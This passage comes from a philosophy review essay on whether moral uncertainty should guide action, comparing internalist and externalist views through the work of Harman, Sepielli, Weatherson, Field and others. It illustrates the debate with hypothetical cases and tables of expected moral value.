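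| **Bernard**, a slaveholder in the early 1800s | Beating disobedient slaves sustains his community's way of life | The abolitionists are right | Don't beat them | Don't beat them |
| **Betsy**, who can press a red button | An adviser thinks it is probably a duty | The adviser thinks it may be gravely wrong | Don't press | Don't press |

Bob is the only one of the four on whom the theories differ. His doubts come from a conservative speaker who didn't dispute any of the facts. Bob knows women are not worse drivers than men, and he has already taught Sue's twin brother. Harman thinks Sue could reasonably resent his refusal, even if she knew he was only trying to avoid a moral risk.

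Both views imply that Bernard should stop beating his slaves, but for different reasons. Harman suspects that cases like his provide much of the motivation for uncertaintism, because it seems so clear that someone with his doubts should stop. On her view, he should stop because he knows that he is beating captives who work for no pay, and his doubts give him no further reason to stop.

Betsy's case shows when moral beliefs do matter. She doesn't know what the button does, but she has sound moral views and knows that her adviser does too, so what the adviser says is evidence about what it does. She should have a credence of about 0.1 that the button will kill or badly hurt someone and about 0.9 that it will do something of minor moral importance, so her risk is now factual, like Barbara's.

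The exception works less well for people with bad moral views. In a footnote, Harman describes Arthur, who hears from an oracle that he has a duty to push a green button. Because his moral views are terrible, he infers that the button must do one of various things that are in fact wrong. According to Actualism, Arthur should not push it, and Harman thinks he would be blameworthy if he did, even though the oracle had truthfully told him it was his duty. She admits that this might seem bizarre, and suggests that it may seem less strange if Arthur is also to blame for his moral beliefs. But this is a considerable weakness in her view, because the oracle's word is the best guidance Arthur has, and he would be acting wrongly by following it. Her definition of Actualism uses the factual beliefs a person actually has. She could avoid this result by using the factual beliefs the person ought to have,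 since Arthur inferred his from bad moral premises.

### Mary's reasoning and George's doubt

An uncertaintist might suspect that the two sides are answering different questions. Bob should teach Sue to drive relative to his factual beliefs alone, but perhaps not relative to all his beliefs, including his moral ones. Harman insists that Actualism also answers the question of what he should do relative to all his beliefs, because one can take a person's moral beliefs into account without deferring to them.

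Harman supports this with an analogy. Mary believes that a certain way of reasoning is good, but it is bad and would lead her to a conclusion, P, that her evidence doesn't support. Harman thinks Mary should not believe P. Mary's approval of the reasoning is a fact about her state of mind, but it doesn't make the reasoning good. So it isn't true in general that people should believe or do whatever follows from the principles they accept.

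George's case is less favourable to Actualism. He has reasoned well and is confident of his conclusion, but someone he respects tells him that this type of reasoning is bad. He isn't convinced, though he now has a credence of 0.1 that the critic is right. Harman agrees it is plausible that George should become a little less confident of his conclusion. She says an Actualist needn't deny this, because it shows only that opinions about how to reason are sometimes relevant, and morality may work differently from epistemology.

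That is a consistent position, but it weakens the analogy. Mary's case shows only that a person's beliefs about what she should do don't settle what she should do, whereas Actualism requires that those beliefs be irrelevant in most moral cases. If a one-in-ten doubt can affect what George should believe, Harman needs a separate argument that a similar doubt can't affect what Bob should do. Sepielli notes that Harman leaves room for positions between uncertaintism and Actualism, and he thinks it would be wrong to read her as treating Actualism as the only alternative to uncertaintism.

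### Harman's dilemma and Sepielli's reply

Harman ends by offering uncertaintists two ways out, both unattractive. They can accept that false moral views excuse people like Max, or they can say that their "should" is relative to moral beliefs alone, which she thinks makes it uninteresting. She compares this to the case of Nora, who knows both that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old and that Tom says it isn't. It is true that Nora should believe Tom relative only to what he says, but nobody needs to know that.

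Sepielli thinks that uncertaintism can be both true and interesting. To avoid excusing Max, he replaces credences with what he calls epistemic probabilities. Someone who believes that it is raining follows the rule "if it is raining, take an umbrella", not "if I believe that it is raining, take an umbrella". Similarly, someone with a slight suspicion that animals matter follows a rule about the chance that they matter, not about her own suspicion. A statement such as "there is a 10% chance that women should not drive" expresses Bob's credence rather than reporting it, so one can reject the statement while agreeing that Bob has the credence. Sepielli puts the chance at about zero, so he agrees with Harman that Bob should teach Sue to drive, and his theory gives Bob no excuse for refusing.

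He answers the charge that the uncertaintist's "should" is uninteresting by explaining what it is for. On his account, the subjectively right act is a person's best try at doing what she has objective reason to do. Nora's "should" is uninteresting because it depends on an arbitrary selection of her evidence. The probabilities of moral claims are not arbitrary in this way, because a person who is unsure what she has reason to do needs them in order to try to do it. She can't use actualism to work out what her best try would be, since she doesn't know which moral theory is true.

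A person might also be unsure how to act under moral uncertainty, unsure how to deal with that, and so on without end. Sepielli replies that the levels may converge. Suppose someone is slightly more confident in a theory that favours A than in one that favours B, but the second theory says more is at stake. Hedging would lead them to do B, and following the more probable theory would lead them to do A. If they are far more confident in hedging, and the stakes in choosing between the two rules are about the same whichever is correct, then both rules, applied to that choice, favour hedging. They therefore do B without ever being certain which rule is correct.

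The two parts of Sepielli's reply don't fit together very well. The uncertaintist's "should" is interesting because Bob can use it to work out his best try. But Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that the speaker is right, so if the stakes seem high enough to him, his best try, given his own beliefs, is to break his promise. Sepielli avoids endorsing this only by judging Bob with probabilities that Bob doesn't accept. The verdict then depends on something outside Bob's own opinions, which is close to what externalists wanted.

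Sepielli has a further proposal that handles this better, which distinguishes "orders" of subjective rightness. The first order depends on the person's factual probabilities and the true moral theory, as in Actualism, and the second depends on the probabilities of the moral theories. He thinks the orders are incommensurable, so there is no overall answer about what Mary should believe or what a morally uncertain person should do. He can therefore agree that Mary's reasoning is bad, and add that something would also be wrong with her if she approved of the reasoning but refused to accept its conclusion. Actualism has no obvious way to account for that second failing.

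### Geyer's reply, and the question of justified belief

Geyer attacks the link between "should" and blame. He thinks it holds only if the "should" and the blame are of the same kind. Doing what one morally should do might free a person from moral blame, but doing what is rational need not. If internalist rules are about rationality, as he recommends, then Max may be rational to kill, given his beliefs, and still be morally to blame. Geyer concludes that Harman's argument works only against a small group of internalist views that nobody defends.

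This avoids Harman's dilemma, because a rational "should" can take all of a person's beliefs into account without excusing her. But if rationality means pursuing one's own ends, it gives Bill, who doesn't care about morality, no reason to be cautious. A rational "should" also can't support Guerrero's claim that Douglas is morally to blame for killing the pig.

Geyer also doubts what Harman says about Max and Gail. He thinks we blame them because we assume their beliefs are unjustified. When he imagines that everyone they had reason to trust taught them that such killings were right, his inclination to blame them weakens considerably. One of his own examples is Glinda, whose moral beliefs about abortion are justified but false. In one version, giving birth would probably kill her and leave her other children without a mother, yet she is confident that abortion is wrong when it isn't. Geyer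 thinks she is not to blame, whatever she does.

Harman had anticipated the appeal to justification. If testimony can justify false moral beliefs, she replied, then it could justify Max's, and he would still be to blame for killing innocent people. In *Moral Testimony Goes Only So Far* (2019), she acknowledges a related tension between two claims she defends, that testimony can give people moral knowledge and that false moral views don't exculpate. But Harman also makes a good point against restricting the excuse to justified beliefs. An honest mistake in factual reasoning can excuse someone even if it leaves her with an unjustified belief. If moral mistakes excuse in the same way, it is unclear why the moral beliefs should have to be justified.

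Biebel argues that, on one family of views, moral ignorance sometimes excuses for the same reason factual ignorance does. On these views, ignorance excuses only if it doesn't result from failing to meet some reasonable standard in forming one's beliefs, and people can meet such standards and still be wrong about morality.

Glinda is a harder case for Harman than Max is for her opponents. Harman accepted in 2011 that if abortion is wrong, then doctors who perform abortions are blameworthy even if they believe it is permissible. Her view therefore implies that on every deeply contested moral question, many thoughtful people are to blame for acting on their views. It is much easier to believe that Max is to blame. But Harman's main argument doesn't depend on this implication. In its original form, uncertaintism implies that anyone who acts on a false moral view is excused if they are certain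 of it. A single blameworthy fanatic is therefore enough to refute uncertaintism, as long as the "should" is a moral one and the link with blame holds. Glinda is a counterexample to the stronger claim that false moral views never excuse anyone.

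## 2019 and after: Weatherson's book, and the replies on symmetry and guidance

Someone can blame Max for his killings and still think that people with moral doubts should be careful, just as they should with an unmarked bottle. In 2014 Weatherson tried to weaken this comparison by pointing to people who are unsure what makes a life go well. In *Normative Externalism*, Weatherson (2019) attacks the comparison directly and extends his view from action to belief. Field (2020), in *Normative Externalism by Brian Weatherson*, quotes his summary that people should follow good principles "because they are good, not because they are one's own".

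Weatherson's main target is what he calls the symmetry argument. According to this argument, we should treat moral and factual uncertainty similarly, externalists treat them very differently, and so externalism is false. Weatherson agrees that he treats them differently but thinks he is right to.

### Guilt, shame and safe options

Some of Weatherson's evidence comes from how people feel about their past mistakes. He compares two cases, which he first used in 2014. Hannah takes her spouse to a good restaurant for their anniversary, but the restaurant has received bad supplies that day and her spouse becomes very ill. Hannibal, whom Weatherson borrowed from Harman, is a father in the 1950s who saves for his son's college education but not his daughter's, so she can't afford to go. Weatherson thinks that when they realise their mistakes, Hannah should feel bad for her spouse but has nothing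 to reproach herself for, while Hannibal should feel guilty and ashamed, however common and sincere his views were.

Weatherson's explanation is that Hannibal did something wrong and Hannah didn't. The usual distinction between objective and subjective wrongness can't account for this, because both made things worse and both acted well by their own standards. So there must be an important kind of wrongness that depends on a person's factual beliefs but not on her moral ones.

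The two cases are not well matched, however, because Hannah had no reason to suspect the food, whereas Hannibal could see his daughter's abilities and hopes. If Hannah had ignored a bad smell from the kitchen, she should feel guilty too. An internalist who ties "should" to a person's evidence can therefore agree with Weatherson about both cases. Internalists who tie "should" to a person's credences have much more difficulty with them, because Hannibal had no doubts.

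Weatherson also compares cases in which a person has a safe option that she knows is not the best. Jill, a doctor, should prescribe the drug that gives partial relief, because one of the other two would kill her patient. Russell (2020), in a review also called *Normative Externalism*, describes Weatherson's moral version of the case. A woman can help her friend get a mid- to late-term abortion, report her to the authorities, or do nothing. She doesn't know whether such an abortion is morally like killing a three-year-old. If it is, helping would make her an accomplice to murder, and if it isn't, reporting her friend would be a gross betrayal. Doing nothing avoids both, but Weatherson thinks she should help her friend or report her, whichever is actually right.

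Doing nothing does seem unattractive, but that may be because it isn't safe. Standing by is a serious wrong if the abortion would be like killing a three-year-old, and if it wouldn't, she is letting down a friend who needs her. Partial relief for a minor skin complaint, by contrast, is nearly as good as a cure, so a fair moral counterpart needs an option that every view ranks close to its best.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord provide one. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would save Anne, but with a disability that halves her welfare, or it would cure Charlotte completely. If Susan splits it, both will survive at slightly less than half of full welfare. She is sure that she should maximise total welfare, but she thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and that it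 counts as much as a human's. Their welfare figures give these totals:

| | Chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing (0.5) | It counts as much as human welfare (0.5) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All to Anne | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Split | 49 | 98 | 73.5 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, but anything else seems reckless. MacAskill and his co-authors conclude that "ought" has a second sense here, since otherwise Susan couldn't believe that she ought to split the drug without rejecting both of the views she is unsure about. They add that if Susan could pay $5 to learn what she would think after long reflection on the value of animals, she should pay before deciding. Yet whichever view is true, giving the drug to the right patient immediately would be better than paying first. An externalist has to say that Susan should give all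 of the drug to one patient without paying to find out which. This is much harder to accept than Weatherson's verdict about Martha's steak.

In *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, Field uses similar cases against Weatherson's 2014 paper and against Harman. In one, Tanishka has a patient whose disorder makes him want his healthy leg removed, and she can't decide whether respecting his autonomy matters more than avoiding harm. She could amputate, or keep him under surveillance to stop him trying to do it himself. Field thinks she should refer him for psychiatric therapy, which will probably help a little and doesn't risk the serious wrong that either of the other options might involve.

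If moral and factual risk are alike, Field has to explain why Martha seems free to order the steak. One of her explanations is that people may take some risks of either kind. Most people think Amber may drive to an art gallery for pleasure, although she might kill someone on the way. Martha also risks little with a single steak, is about 90% confident, and has studied the question as carefully as anyone could ask. Field thinks we judge her more harshly if any of these details change, for example if she chooses a lifetime of eating meat, or if we replace her with Nora, a philosophy student who is just as confident but has never bothered to read the arguments. This convincingly explains why Martha is a poor test, but it doesn't show that moral risk matters, because an externalist can criticise Nora for failing to think without criticising her for taking a risk.

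Field also considers a worry about moral progress. If people should play safe whenever they have moral doubts, reformers such as Rosa Parks might seem reckless, since most of the authorities around them disagreed. Field replies that the disagreement of biased people is weak evidence, so Parks could be justifiably confident. This reply defends confident reformers, but a reformer who acted despite serious doubts would still count as reckless, even though many people would admire her more for having acted despite them.

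### The dilemma

Weatherson then argues that internalists can't say which principles people should follow. In Russell's reconstruction, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that what matters most is following one's own principles, whatever they are. Then Robespierre did what matters most when he had people executed during the Terror.
2. To avoid this, an internalist can require the principles to be ones that it is rational for the person to accept.
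3. If "rational" means that the principles fit the rest of what the person believes, including his beliefs about the evidence, some fanatics will still pass. Antoine, for example, thinks his evidence shows that people who threaten to play a prank on 101 victims should be killed.
4. If it means that the evidence really does support the principles, Antoine fails. But the internalist is now judging Antoine's beliefs by a standard that he may not accept, which is externalism about belief.

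An internalist who accepts the fourth step can't then complain that externalists judge people's actions by standards they don't accept.

In his summary of the chapter, Weatherson raises the further problem that people can be wrong about what their own principles require, as well as about the facts and about morality. Suppose a magistrate believes in punishing nobody more harshly than the crime deserves, and hangs a boy for stealing bread because he sincerely thinks the boy deserves it. He has broken both the correct principles and his own, while believing that he was following his own. If all ignorance deserves the same treatment, we should be able to say something good about him, as we can about someone who makes an honest factual mistake. Weatherson thinks we can say nothing plausible of that kind. He concludes that not all ignorance is alike, so internalists have no good reason to insist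 that moral ignorance must be like factual ignorance.

That conclusion is too quick, because someone could have particular reasons for comparing moral and factual doubt without thinking that all ignorance is the same. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would also find something good to say about Robespierre. They distinguish how well a person's preferences fit her moral beliefs from whether those beliefs are true, and think we can make both assessments. Similarly, a person deceived by an evil demon may reason very well but know almost nothing. Weatherson could accept this and reply that Robespierre's consistency matters little compared with what he did.

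Russell thinks the dilemma overlooks a middle standard, which is whether people did the best they could. Weatherson comes close to it early in the book, in discussing Descartes' view that someone who makes a good-faith effort to do her best has nothing to repent. Antoine and Robespierre fail this test, because Antoine didn't think hard enough and Robespierre ignored what was in front of him. But Russell thinks Huckleberry Finn would have done wrong but been blameless if he had carefully weighed what he learned from Jim against what everyone he trusted had taught him, and had then turned Jim in.

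This is an attractive standard for blame, but it doesn't help much with the dilemma. Russell agrees that turning Jim in would still have been wrong, and Weatherson's claim is mainly about what is wrong. Whether people have done their best also doesn't depend on whether they think they have. Antoine may be sure he thought hard enough, and Russell judges him by a standard Antoine would reject.

### "Do the right thing"

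Critics most often complain that externalism is useless to anyone who has to decide what to do. In one of Weatherson's cases, pranksters will play a prank on Vicky and 100 other people unless Zania herself plays it on Vicky. Weatherson says that Zania should do it if consequentialism is true and shouldn't if deontology is true, and he adds, "And that's all there is to say about this case." Russell compares this answer to the advice in Spike Lee's film *Do the Right Thing*, in which an old man tells Mookie always to do the right thing. The advice doesn't help Mookie when he has to choose between letting a mob attack a pizzeria's owner and turning its anger on the building. Russell admits that "do the best you can" might not have helped Mookie much either.

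Weatherson had answered this complaint in 2014, drawing partly on Harman. Internalists disagree among themselves, so a person who turns to them for guidance may not know which to follow. He imagines an agent with credences of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 in moral theories X, Y and Z. Of her four options, A is the right one, but she thinks it would be horrible. The values of the other three options are as follows, where a negative value means that the theory forbids the option.

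| | X (0.5) | Y (0.1) | Z (0.4) | Probability of being permissible | Expected moral value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0.6 | −8 |
| C | 0 | −30 | −10 | 0.5 | −7 |
| D | −1 | −5 | 0 | 0.4 | −1 |

(Weatherson gives D an expected value of −2, but the slip doesn't affect the ranking.) Lockhart's basic rule ranks B first, because it is most likely to be permissible, and D last. Sepielli's rule ranks D first and B last. The agent can't decide between the two rules, so she adopts her own, never to do what a plausible theory of moral uncertainty ranks last. She therefore chooses C, which neither of their rules ranks first.

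Lockhart's amended rule would also favour D, but someone else could defend the basic one, so the agent's problem is real. Anyone who criticises her choice has to use a standard that she may sincerely reject. Weatherson concludes that every theorist has to be "a little bit externalist", and that if people must answer to an outside standard, it is better for that standard to concern what is really valuable than a technical rule for handling uncertainty.

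This shows that no rule can guide someone who doubts every rule, but not that all rules are equally unhelpful. The agent can use her own credences to work out what Sepielli's rule recommends, but she can't work out by calculation that A is right.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't think the regress is a serious threat. A person could be uncertain at any given level, but it doesn't follow that she could be uncertain at every level at once, and human minds can't consider very many levels. They suggest that she follow the theory at the lowest level where she is no longer uncertain. Weatherson's agent is unsure about morality and about whether to follow Lockhart or Sepielli, but she has settled on a rule for choosing between those two, so on their suggestion she should do C. That stops the regress, but it doesn't answer Weatherson's point about outside standards, because she might reject their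 suggestion as well. It also means she should choose C, which is nearly as bad as B in expectation, just because she happened to settle on a rule that favours it.

In *Metanormative Regress*, Tarsney accepts that some standard must apply to people whatever they think of it. He imagines an agent with unlimited powers of reasoning but no special insight into morality. At every level, she should give at least a little credence to some rule that forbids what she is thinking of doing. If no rule applied to her until she had dealt with her doubts about it, she could never rationally do anything, which Tarsney finds unacceptable.

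But it needn't be the true moral theory. Tarsney proposes the enkratic principle, roughly that people should act on their beliefs about what they have reason to do. He interprets it as a rule to maximise expected value across moral theories. Weatherson's agent should therefore do D, even if she doubts Sepielli's rule.

Tarsney's proposal is the best of these replies, because it concedes what Weatherson's example shows and denies that anything more follows. He must explain why doubts about morality should affect what it is rational for a person to do, but doubts about rationality should not. He answers that being rational consists in responding to one's beliefs about one's reasons, and that beliefs about rationality are not beliefs about one's reasons. An externalist could accept this as an account of rationality but insist that morality is different. Tarsney doesn't think his opponents would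 be satisfied with that, and one of them, Hedden, denies that any interesting sense of "ought" depends on uncertainty about fundamental moral facts.

### Being unsure about externalism

Johnson King (2022), in *Who's Afraid of Normative Externalism?*, asks what someone should do if she thinks externalism might be true. She is inclined to believe that people should maximise expected moral value, but she isn't certain, and she thinks a good rule should handle doubts about itself. In her example, an agent has credences of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in three moral theories, which give a certain act values of 2, 6 and 50. Its expected value is 12.4. If externalism is true, however, the act is worth whatever the true theory says. The agent doesn't know which theory that is, so she is missing a value she needs to complete her calculation. She could use the highest and lowest values the act might have, but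 the ranges for different acts often overlap, and then she can't rank them.

Johnson King's solution is to divide the agent's credence in externalism among the three theories. If that credence is 0.025, she should give 0.015 to externalism and the first theory both being true, and 0.005 to externalism combined with each of the other two theories. Together these contribute 0.31 to the act's value (0.015 × 2 + 0.005 × 6 + 0.005 × 50), which is the same as 12.4 multiplied by 0.025. So credence in externalism has the same effect as credence in maximising expected value. Johnson King concludes that people who maximise can safely ignore externalism.

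This result makes the complaint about guidance harder to dismiss. By this calculation, even someone completely convinced of externalism would do just what a maximiser does, and it is hard to say what else her conviction could lead her to do. The result does not show that externalism is false, since an externalist would deny that credences matter at this level, just as she denies it at the level below. Johnson King also accepts that her method leaves out the possibility that the true theory is one in which the agent has no credence, and people like Max may be in that position.

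Johnson King sets aside the problem of comparing values across moral theories. Weatherson thinks it is less of a problem for internalists than people sometimes suggest, because everyone has to solve it.

### Belief and hypocrisy

In the second half of the book, Weatherson defends a view he calls Change Evidentialism. If a person's attitude to a claim is rational, she is not rationally required to change it unless her evidence for or against the claim changes. Evidence that she is bad at reasoning doesn't count. In one example, Danail, whom Milica knows to be reliable, tells her that he saw a friend of theirs at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at judging testimony. Weatherson thinks she should stay just as confident, because learning about the drug gives her no reason to think that Danail is unreliable or that their friend was somewhere else.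 By the same standard, George need not lose any confidence when a critic doubts his way of reasoning. Weatherson even thinks that someone can rationally believe a claim while believing that it is irrational for her to believe it.

Russell considers Milica's case a counterexample to Weatherson's principle, and Weatherson grants that a single counterexample would refute it. If Milica learned that Danail was lying, she could no longer trust what he had told her. Russell thinks the drug has the same effect, because she can no longer trust her own reasoning about what he said. Russell's view is more plausible than Weatherson's. Weatherson distinguishes the rationality of a belief from the wisdom of the believer, so he could say that Milica would be unwise to ignore the drug, but most people would also call it irrational. The case also matters for Weatherson's ethics, because if evidence about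 her own reasoning can change what Milica should believe, internalists can require moral beliefs to fit the evidence without becoming externalists of his kind.

Weatherson's view of hypocrisy changed between the paper and the book. In 2014 he considered someone who is almost sure that eating meat is wrong but eats it anyway, in a world where it is in fact permissible. He criticized this person as a hypocrite, since giving up on morality for a tastier lunch shows bad character. Huckleberry Finn also acts against his moral beliefs, but he does it for Jim's freedom, which is neither trivial nor selfish. By 2019 Weatherson held that there is nothing wrong with hypocrisy and that, whenever a hypocritical act seems wrong, some other feature of the act explains why. Robespierre would have done less harm if he had been more of a hypocrite. Russell suggests that hypocrisy might still be a vice in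 people whose principles are good.

The later view fits better with the rest of Weatherson's position, because a rule against hypocrisy would make people's own principles important after all. But it also makes it harder for him to explain what the meat-eater does wrong. The meat-eater's lunch is no more trivial or selfish than Martha's, and Weatherson doesn't think Martha does anything wrong. The two differ only in what they believe about eating meat. If that belief doesn't explain what is wrong with the meat-eater's behaviour, it is hard to see what else could.
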